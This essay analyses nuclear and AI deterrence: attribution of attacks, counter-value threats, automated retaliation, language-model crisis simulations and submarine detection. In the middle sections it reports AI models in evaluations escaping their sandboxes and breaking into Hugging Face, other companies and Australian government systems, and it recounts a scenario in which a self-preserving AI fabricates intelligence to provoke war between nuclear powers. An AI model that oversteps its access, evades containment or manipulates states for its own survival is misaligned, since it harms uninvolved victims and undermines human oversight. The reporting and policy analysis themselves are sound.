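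This avoids false alarms by forbidding harmless projects along with dangerous ones. MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some of the benefits of AI. The larger problem, which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr saw in MAIM, is that a rival that must give up its whole AI program has little reason to obey. Governments therefore have to choose between a modest demand that they can hardly check, such as a ban on automated research, and a broader one that they can check but the rival will probably refuse.

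The early line is also harder to defend because large data centers already exist. A limit below their present size would require countries to dismantle or divide them, which again makes the demand compellence. If developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power, as DeepSeek did, governments would also have to keep lowering the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja think inspections could eventually help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins, so they and MIRI disagree less about where the line should eventually be than about whether the threat of sabotage can move it there.

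### How quickly a victim can identify an attacker

Retaliation for an attack raises fewer problems of definition, but the victim has to know whom to punish. Nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect because it is hard to launch a missile anonymously. Satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes, and its path leads back to the launch site. A missile from a submarine in the open ocean would leave more doubt, though only a few countries have such submarines.

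| Attack | When the victim is likely to notice | When it is likely to know who did it | What may remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launch | Within minutes | Within minutes | Whether the warning is a false alarm |
| AI-run cyberattack | Within days, or not at all | Within days if the operator admits it, otherwise perhaps never | Whether a government ordered it |
| Engineered pathogen | After days or weeks, once people fall ill | After years, or never | Whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate |

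An engineered pathogen is the hardest attack to detect and trace. The first patients might fall ill far from where someone released it, and doctors would have to realize that the outbreak was unusual before anyone looked for a culprit. Scientists and governments still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI spent years investigating the wrong scientist. It took almost seven years to name the one it held responsible, who died before prosecutors could charge him. If AI lets people with less training make dangerous pathogens, investigators will have more suspects to rule out.

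In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its network. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole operation, taking thousands of actions from temporary computers that soon disappeared. The company used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. It knew in detail what the intruder had done, but not which AI model the agents used or who was running them.

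OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity in their own systems on July 19 and connected it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day. On July 21, ten days after the models first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had been responsible. That is fast for attributing a cyberattack. But a government that had ordered the attack would not have admitted it, and Hugging Face's analysis, though excellent, might then have failed to identify the attacker.

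Identifying the model would not necessarily have shown which country was responsible either. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine how it works, so anyone can download the model and run it on a private computer. Hugging Face used one called GLM-5.2 for its own investigation because the safety filters on leading commercial models had blocked its requests to analyze the attack. An attacker in one country can use a model made in another, so where a model was made is weak evidence of who used it.

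Slow attribution weakens a threat of retaliation less than uncertain attribution does. An attacker that expects to be identified eventually still has reason to fear retaliation, because the victim's government can freeze assets or attack a power grid months later. Speed matters more when the attack is still spreading, or when it comes during a military crisis and leaders feel they must respond before they know who did it.

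### Attacks that no government ordered

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company ordering it. The company was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Asking which government stood to gain would have misled an investigator.

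Anthropic, another leading AI company, then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations, beginning in April. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, the access was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations in late July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident. KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that Anthropic's review had missed it.

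Two of these cases show how little the choice of victim can reveal. One model, unable to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 real ones and broke into a company with weak defenses. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that the model did not know existed. Chance and weak security determined who the victims were, but intelligence analysts looking for a strategic pattern might have seen one anyway.

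On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines also breached a government portal run by Services Australia, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent did not reach individuals' medical records, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach in August and told Australia in September through a general email address. OpenAI apologized for the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Days later, it disclosed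 another break-in at an Australian government agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

Australia, an American ally, learned of the June breach long after it was over. Suppose instead that the agent had entered a Chinese government network during a crisis over Taiwan, and Chinese security staff had caught it at once. They might have correctly traced the intrusion to a leading American AI company but wrongly concluded that Washington had ordered it. An American denial would not have settled the matter, since a guilty government would also deny it.

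Threats of retaliation cannot deter an attack that nobody decided to make. They could persuade a government to supervise its AI companies more closely, if it expected to share the blame for their accidents. But they could also make companies and governments less willing to admit an accident, because an admission might start an international crisis. In the Hugging Face case, it was the admission that identified the attacker.

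Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on how to report accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact includes prompt reporting, which could serve a similar purpose for AI. A rival would have to believe the report, and would be more likely to if it came with logs that outside experts could check.

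### An AI that sets two nuclear powers against each other

Strategists have long worried about catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party deliberately provokes or escalates a conflict between two nuclear powers. They usually took the third party to be a smaller state, an ally or a terrorist group. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) suggests that it could be an AI system that earns money to pay for its own computing power and operates without human involvement.

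Such a system would not need access to nuclear weapons. In one of Panda's examples, the system poses online as an independent analyst and builds a record of accurate reports about a country's missiles. During a crisis, it publishes fabricated evidence that the country has moved warheads to a forward base, and the rival's intelligence service believes the evidence because the source has never been wrong. In other examples, the system pays a militia to start violence on a disputed border or sends false messages between the two governments.

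Panda also suggests a possible motive for the AI. If two nuclear-armed states were competing to regulate computing power, and their rules threatened the computers the AI ran on, a crisis between them might help the AI survive. It could then attack one state and make the other appear responsible. Even if the victim discovered that an AI had carried out the attack, it might think its rival controlled the AI.

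None of the 2026 incidents involved a system like this. The models were running on their developers' computers, and Anthropic found no evidence that its models had pursued goals of their own. One of them tried and failed to raise money for a phone number it needed to open an account, then completed the task by finding a free email service. The evidence that an AI can support itself financially is therefore weak, but the incidents show AI systems getting around obstacles and using outside services in ways their developers had not planned.

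Panda's false analyst seems easier to produce than a self-supporting AI, because a government or a terrorist group could direct it. A state that wanted its two rivals to fight could use the same methods and, if caught, blame a runaway system. This denial would be more plausible because such accidents are possible.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military made plans to intercept the ship. This dangerous situation arose without any malicious third party. CNN revealed it in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

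According to CNN's account, reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military planes were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst at a special operations command had used AI to produce it and that a chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war."

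The account rests on four anonymous sources, and only some of them described the boarding party and the planes. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying, and that the American command for the Middle East did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Boarding the ship might not have led to war, since China might only have protested, but it could easily have caused a serious confrontation between two nuclear powers over a violation that never happened.

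Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that people worried about AI escaping human control paid little attention to the story, in which a human analyst was using the software as intended. The story is also a good example of Arnold's false alarm. A state monitoring a rival's AI projects would have far more data than its analysts could read, and would probably use AI to sort through it. Errors of this kind could then enter the intelligence it uses to decide whether to sabotage a data center.

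Officials had just enough time to go back to the evidence behind the report and catch the mistake. A ship's cargo is fairly simple to check, but evidence that a rival had automated its AI research might consist of technical messages and records of computer use that few officials could interpret. Officials would probably turn to another AI system to explain them.

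## Would a threat against cities or an economy be believed?

A government that has identified its attacker still has to decide whether to carry out its counter-value threat. Doing so could mean killing millions of people in a country that can do the same in return. A rival that expects the government to hold back has little to fear. In the earlier inequality, this corresponds to a low value of c, the chance that the victim carries out its threat.

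### Retaliation that destroys the retaliator

Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack blacks out half of the United States for a month, and Washington knows which nuclear-armed rival ordered it. Destroying one of the rival's cities would not restore the power, and the rival would probably destroy an American city in return. Threatening to destroy a city made sense as a way to prevent the attack, but once the attack has happened, the president has good reasons not to carry out the threat, and the rival can work this out beforehand.

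A threat to retaliate is harder to believe when the victim is an ally. In *Out of the Loop*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recall that French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris." A nuclear strike would also end a tradition of non-use that has lasted since 1945, and could bring sanctions and isolation, even if the target could not retaliate in kind. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, though North Vietnam had none.

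The best reply is Schelling's idea of "the threat that leaves something to chance." Two climbers are tied together on a mountain, and one wants something from the other. If the first climber threatens to jump, the threat is hard to believe, because both would die. But the first climber can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill them both, and the second may give in to end the danger.

Governments can raise the risk of war by putting nuclear forces on alert or letting junior commanders decide when to fire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alert creates a 3 percent chance of a war in which each side would lose 100 units. The expected loss is 3 units, enough to deter a rival that hopes to gain 2. The rival doesn't have to believe that anyone would choose war, only that one might start anyway. But the state that ordered the alert runs the same risk, so the stake has to be worth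 more than 3 units to it.

This method takes time, because the danger has to build while the rival can still change course. It could work against an AI project that takes a year or an invasion that takes weeks. It is much less useful against a cyberattack that is over before the victim notices it.

### Whether nuclear threats can coerce

Scholars disagree about how much governments have gained from such threats. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence from statistics and case studies that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defense. They think nuclear blackmail fails because nobody believes a state would launch a nuclear attack for an offensive political purpose. Matthew Kroenig, in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), argues that a state with a superior arsenal can get its way more often because it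 would suffer less than its opponent in a nuclear war and so can take more risk in a crisis. Other scholars question his evidence.

The Kargil War of 1999 shows how hard this is to settle. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. India drove them out, which supports Sechser and Fuhrmann. But India also kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control, so Pakistan's nuclear weapons may have limited the war even though they didn't let Pakistan keep the territory.

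The two camps disagree less about self-defense, since both accept that nuclear weapons can deter a major attack on the homeland. That could include an engineered epidemic if the victim could trace it to the attacker. A threat to destroy a rival's cities unless it shuts down its AI research is much weaker, because the rival has attacked nobody and the threat is meant to make it stop something it is already doing, which is called compellence. Robert Art and Kelly Greenhill reviewed the literature and concluded that nuclear compellence is "not impossible, but it is difficult and dangerous to execute."

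Kroenig's argument also implies that a state leading in AI might be able to coerce a rival. If AI helped that state defend itself against missiles or destroy them before launch, it would have less to lose in a war. The same capabilities would make the weaker side's counter-value threat less believable, and less damaging if carried out.

### Attacks too small for the threat

Most AI-enabled attacks would do far less harm than a nuclear strike, and an attacker can deliberately keep them small. They raise a problem that strategists call the stability–instability paradox, usually traced to a 1965 essay by Glenn Snyder. If two countries are confident that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a smaller conflict. Pakistan's plan at Kargil depended on this reasoning.

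AI may give states more options at the lower levels of conflict. An attacker could corrupt hospital records, stop a port for two days or slowly drain money from banks, and choose the amount of damage in advance. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 operation against Iran's nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. These cases show that states already use cyberattacks in limited operations, but they don't test the paradox because neither Iran nor Venezuela had nuclear weapons.

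One reply is to make the threat smaller too. The table uses invented numbers for a victim that wants to deter an attack worth 8 to the attacker.

| Threatened response | Loss to the attacker (L) | Chance that the victim does it (c) | Threat is worth (c × L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike on a city | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Blackout of a region | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| Freezing of foreign assets | 15 | 70% | 10.5 |

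The nuclear strike would be by far the most destructive response, but threatening it deters least because the attacker hardly believes the victim would carry it out. Both economic threats are enough to deter an attacker that expects to be identified. This is the strongest argument for counter-value threats that do not involve mass killing. But the attacker can respond to a regional blackout with another attack, so both sides also need some idea of where to stop.

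Another reply is that nobody can be sure a small conflict will stay small. If a cyberattack on a port might lead to nuclear war, the attacker has to consider that risk even if the victim would never order a nuclear strike over a port. AI could increase the risk through machine miscalculation, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and systems that bypass the points at which people can stop escalation (Horowitz 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). These dangers might discourage small attacks, but they would also make any attack that happened more likely to escalate.

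### When an attacker fears something worse

A threat against cities may also fail because the rival expects a comparable loss if it holds back. This is the problem of R in the earlier inequality, and it is particularly serious for AI because many leaders seem to see second place as defeat.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) contrasts the AI race with older arms races. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched about 59 percent as many capital ships as Britain, yet its fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War. China has deterred the United States with about 16 percent as many warheads. Few leaders would accept either ratio in AI, because they fear that a country that falls behind might never catch up. A government that expects to lose its independence by falling behind may think it has little to protect by giving in to a threat.

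But the loss of independence is only predicted, while the cities and the economy already exist, so officials who doubt that AI will bring permanent dominance have good reason to oppose risking them for it. The state making the threat can also try to make second place less frightening for its rival. Suppose the rival would gain 20 by racing to superintelligence and expects to lose 40 by holding back. The threatened loss would have to exceed 60 to deter it, so a threat of 30 is too weak. If inspections and a share of the benefits cut the expected loss from holding back to 5, the same threat is enough. Without those measures, even doubling the threat to 60 would leave it slightly too weak, and would probably make it harder to believe.

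### Opponents with no city to lose

A terrorist group without territory has no capital city or power grid to threaten. Its members may be willing to die, and retaliation against the country where they are hiding might bring them new recruits. An AI system outside human control has no population to threaten. It might need computers and money, but a threat to take them away would work only if the system understood the threat, believed it and expected to keep them by complying. People who are trying to shut the system down anyway would struggle to make a credible promise to leave it alone.

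A government can instead threaten states that help such a group or fail to supervise such a system. In its 2018 nuclear review, the United States promised to hold "fully accountable" any state that helped terrorists obtain or use nuclear devices. A similar promise could cover a state that gave a terrorist group an AI-designed pathogen.

This may not be enough even when the threat is real. In 2001 the United States demanded that the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden. They refused, and lost power within months. Carelessness is even harder to punish severely, because few people would believe a threat to destroy a country's cities after one of its companies lost control of a model. They might believe a threat of sanctions or a large demand for compensation. Denial, such as better disease surveillance and tighter control of large computers, is more promising than punishment against the group or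 the AI system itself.

### The law on attacking civilians

International law treats deliberate attacks on civilians as a crime whatever the reason for them. The main rules are in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to distinguish between civilians and military targets. An attacker may not strike a military target if it expects excessive harm to civilians compared with the direct military advantage. The treaty also forbids reprisals against civilians, and threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among them. A plain threat to kill a city's population therefore breaks the treaty even if nobody carries it out.

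The nuclear powers have avoided some of these obligations. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts that attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets. Britain and France joined but declared that the protocol's new rules do not cover nuclear weapons. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether this applied in extreme self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that part, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

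American policy has moved far from McNamara's estimates of how many Soviet citizens a retaliatory strike should kill. Guidance that the Defense Department summarized in 2013 requires nuclear plans to follow the law of armed conflict and says the United States "will not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects." An American president who openly threatened a city would contradict this policy. Officers also have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, which gives a rival another reason to doubt the threat.

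The law is less clear about economic targets. The protocol allows attacks only on objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. The United States reads this as including industries that sustain a war, while many other governments read it more narrowly. A power station that supplies a military base may be a legitimate target if the harm to civilians is not excessive. The law prohibits bombing apartment buildings to lower property values, even if the elite hold much of their wealth in them, and the most destructive version of Speece's proposal might require such bombing. Other rules apply to freezing assets, which is not an attack in this sense.

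Kristensen and colleagues think a rival might not believe a threat against cities, partly because carrying it out would so clearly violate the law. But because strikes on military targets would also kill millions, they call the humanitarian distinction between targeting cities and targeting military sites "largely academic." Although American plans avoid targeting civilians, a rival therefore can't conclude from this that its cities are safe. The United States gets much of the deterrent effect of a counter-value threat without making one, so anyone who objects to threatening civilians has reason to object to this policy too.

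### Why automation adds credibility and danger together

Automating retaliation would remove the leader who might hold back. The Soviet Union came close to doing this with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone had switched the system on, it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion with radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors. If it detected one and then could not communicate with the Soviet leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a junior official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead.

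The Soviet Dead Hand system was meant to guarantee retaliation after a strike had killed the country's leaders, though a person still had to decide whether to launch. It may still exist in some form. The system gave Soviet leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because they knew that someone could retaliate even if they died. But Moscow kept it secret during the Cold War, so it could not have deterred American leaders who didn't know about it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Dead Hand as a defensive precedent for a more aggressive threat. A state could invade a neighbor and then announce that a computer would launch nuclear weapons if anyone came to help. The article also mentions two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want the United States to build its own dead hand to deter attacks on Washington.

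A rival may believe a threat of suicidal retaliation if a computer controls the response, because the computer would retaliate regardless of the consequences. But it would also retaliate if the warning of an attack were false. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a computer error and did not report an attack to his superiors. A system that retaliated automatically might have started a nuclear war. Machine learning makes such mistakes harder to prevent, because engineers can't easily see how a system reaches its conclusions and have no data from real nuclear wars to train it on.

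A modest improvement in deterrence would not justify automating nuclear retaliation, because any attack that still occurred would start a nuclear war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state faces a 40 percent chance of a cyberattack that would cause a loss of 10, and everyone knows its leaders would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Its expected loss is 4. If it automates retaliation, an attack will also start a nuclear war, which adds a loss of 100. Automation then makes the state better off only if it cuts the chance of an attack below about 3.6 percent. If there is also a 1 percent chance of a launch by mistake, the chance of an attack must fall below about 2.7 percent.

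### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find automated threats more convincing. They asked British citizens and members of Parliament to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In this scenario, the war in Ukraine has ended, Putin is still in power, and Britain, as a NATO member, has promised to help defend Estonia.

In the first experiment, in September 2023, all 800 citizens first read a scenario in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read one of two stronger versions, in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, an AI system would launch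 the weapon if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. This version also said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

After the vague warning, 35 percent of citizens thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its forces, compared with 56 percent after the threats that explicitly mentioned nuclear weapons. Support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 percent.

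A second experiment, with about 1,060 citizens in February 2024, left out the sentences on whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, used this milder wording with 117 members of Parliament, each of whom read both the automated and the human-controlled threat in random order. The table compares the two threats.

| Effect of automating the threat | Citizens, 2023 | Citizens, 2024 | Members of Parliament, 2024 |
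|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In 2023, 20 percent of the citizens strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the human-controlled one. The politicians put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at about 39 percent in both versions, yet were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and so more cautious, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected the second effect, but they mainly argued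 that automation works by making the threat more believable, and the politicians' answers do not support that. In War on the Rocks, they write that the automated threats "were more credible," which was true for the citizens but not for the politicians.

The accident figures are a bigger problem for the theory. A threat gives people a reason to obey only if disobeying makes disaster more likely. In the 2023 experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO attacked and by more than 13 points if it did not. On this theory, automation gave people no more reason to obey, yet strong opposition to defying Putin nearly doubled. Perhaps people wanted to avoid anything connected with the automated system, or assumed that backing down would end the crisis and the danger of an accident with it.

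The preprint also found signs that threats can backfire. Compared with the vague warning, explicit nuclear threats made citizens see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for significantly higher defense spending, and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation made no significant difference to any of these views once the threat was explicit. Schwartz and Horowitz think opinions may already have been too strong to move much further. They did not ask the politicians these questions.

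These experiments are good evidence that the wording of a nuclear threat can change opinions, but only moderate evidence about what a cabinet would do. Nobody was in real danger, and the politicians answered a short survey without advisers or allies. Participants were also certain that the system was on, whereas leaders in a real crisis might suspect a bluff. In the experiments, the threat helped an aggressor keep what it had seized. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation might also make a nuclear threat meant to deter a major cyberattack more believable, but they did not test this.

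Official promises might limit the temptation to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz name the United States, China, Britain and France as countries that have publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons, and say Russia has not. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, as having made similar statements. They may disagree because they define the commitment differently. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), governments' positions remain unclear and they have not agreed on what "human control" means. By some definitions, Dead Hand would comply, because an official in the bunker made the final decision.

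### Language models in simulated crises

AI could affect how a state responds to threats even if people keep control of its weapons, because leaders may ask AI for advice. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes simulated crises in which language models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

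On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and population centers. Occasionally, a random accident made a nuclear move more severe than the one the model had chosen.

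At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefield or other limited strikes, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side escalated to threatening the other's major cities, so the games test counter-value threats. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened cities or went further | All-out nuclear war |
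|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice, which was a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

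Payne calls the missing concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming," but the game's rules help explain them. The side that escalated further on a given turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat against cities had its full effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded using one. The briefings also discouraged restraint. In one, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation," and in another, backing down would make allies defect.

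Deadlines mattered for a similar reason. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one. Near the end of a game, a losing player had nothing to gain by waiting and would not face the long-term consequences of a nuclear strike. Real leaders can face deadlines too, but their countries have to live with those consequences.

Payne also argues that believable threats can speed up a war instead of preventing one. The main example is a game between two copies of Claude, which treated each other's threats as credible and fought a nuclear war that ended on the seventh turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also treated each other as credible, but they went 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Two games are too few to show that credibility caused either result.

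The study had no human players. The New York Post nevertheless reported that AI models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, and AI Frontiers called the headline accurate. People have avoided nuclear war in real crises since 1945, but they might also use nuclear weapons freely in a game with these rules.

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI published a benchmark that provides contrasting evidence. They asked eight models to choose a response to 76 crises, varying which country was acting and how the question described the danger. The scoring did not reward escalation. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model, and chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent.

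GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games but almost never chose nuclear use in the benchmark. The results are not directly comparable, since a model has many chances to escalate in a game but only one in the benchmark. Still, the contrast suggests that the rules and the prompt strongly influenced Payne's results.

The benchmark's results on consistency are more worrying. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and on average a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike at least once and something milder at least once. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy.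 Without human answers for comparison, nobody can say whether experts would have been more consistent.

Neither study shows how a government with AI advisers would respond to a counter-value threat. AI Frontiers argues that leaders will not hand the decision to launch to a machine, or follow its advice against their own judgment. It cites an American defense law for fiscal year 2025 that calls for human involvement, and a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The legal affairs site Lawfare has noted that, as far as anyone knew, Trump had not withdrawn from that agreement.

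This is reassuring about the final decision, but a leader who rejects a chatbot's recommendation may still rely on an intelligence summary or a list of options that AI helped write, as the American military did with the false report about the Chinese ship. The software may recommend defiance if an aide asks how to avoid looking weak before a deadline, and the opposite if an aide asks how to prevent a war. The state making the threat would not know which question the aide had asked.

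## Could AI remove a rival's ability to retaliate?

Threats of nuclear retaliation work only if enough weapons survive a first strike, and some writers expect advanced AI to make those weapons easy to destroy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bold version of this claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought superintelligence would probably give a country enough of a military advantage to destroy a rival's nuclear forces preemptively. Better sensors and analysis would find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines, and vast numbers of tiny drones would disable the weapons.

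In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), Goldstein and Salib warn that whether AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate matters more than which country builds AGI first. If nuclear arsenals stay usable, they argue, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. If they don't, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because threatened countries will take desperate risks to keep their ability to strike back. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which will happen. They think people often underrate how much AI could change, but also too easily imagine an AI for which nothing is difficult. Nuclear weapons are simple by modern standards, and nobody can hack them directly because they are not on a network.

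Winter-Levy and Lalwani discussed the technical problems in their March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. An attacker could destroy the weapons, stop the order to fire from reaching them, or intercept the missiles after launch. It could also combine these methods, using interceptors to stop missiles that the first strike missed.

### Finding submarines

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater, and growing noise from shipping makes them even harder to hear. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one submarine would gain very little.

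AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sources. Sonar might pick up a trace of sound, a magnetic detector might register a slight disturbance from a steel hull, and a satellite might detect a ripple on the surface. None of these would be convincing alone, but software might link them to the same submarine. Underwater drones could then follow it.

The surface waves a submarine creates are of limited use for finding it. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) explain in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimeters. Satellite radar might detect these, but only if its operators already knew where to point it. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 meters produces no detectable waves.

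Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more optimistic about satellites. He proposes large fleets of them, some carrying radar and others carrying lasers that could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather. AI would make the satellites cheap enough to build at that scale. But lower prices help only if each satellite can detect a slow, deep submarine, and that is the point in dispute. In a talk at MIT, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, the nuclear engineer Eli Sanchez concluded that space-based sensors and lasers would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future. Quantum sensors would not help much either, because they don't address the problems that currently limit detection.

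The most recent detailed assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), is also the most reassuring. Sanchez finds that the only technology in this debate that can improve submarine detection is AI that analyzes sounds picked up by passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal. He expects gradual gains and thinks a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. His evidence about AI comes from unclassified research, so it can't rule out secret progress.

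Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reaches a similar conclusion for the next 20 years and beyond. Software that is more sensitive to faint sounds will also raise more false alarms, and better processing generally can't make up for quieter submarines in a noisier sea. Russia and China also protect their missile submarines by keeping them near their own coasts, where they can install sensors, lay mines and send aircraft against American submarines that come looking. American missile submarines are quieter and can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean.

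China is nevertheless investing heavily. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes a network of sensors from the seabed to space across the western Pacific. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that China's undersea expansion was arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. The network could make the western Pacific much more dangerous for American attack submarines. It is less of a threat to missile submarines, which can reach their targets from thousands of miles away without entering those waters.

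### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry some of their missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, because trucks are visible from above and satellites already collect more images than analysts can study. AI doesn't have to locate each launcher exactly, because narrowing the area where one might be reduces the number of warheads an attacker needs to destroy everything in that area.

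Darkness and clouds limit ordinary satellite cameras, which Fetter and Sankaran estimate can see the ground during only about 30 percent of hours. Using hourly weather records for 2021, they found that two American submarine bases and two bomber bases would all have been visible at once for less than 1 percent of the year.

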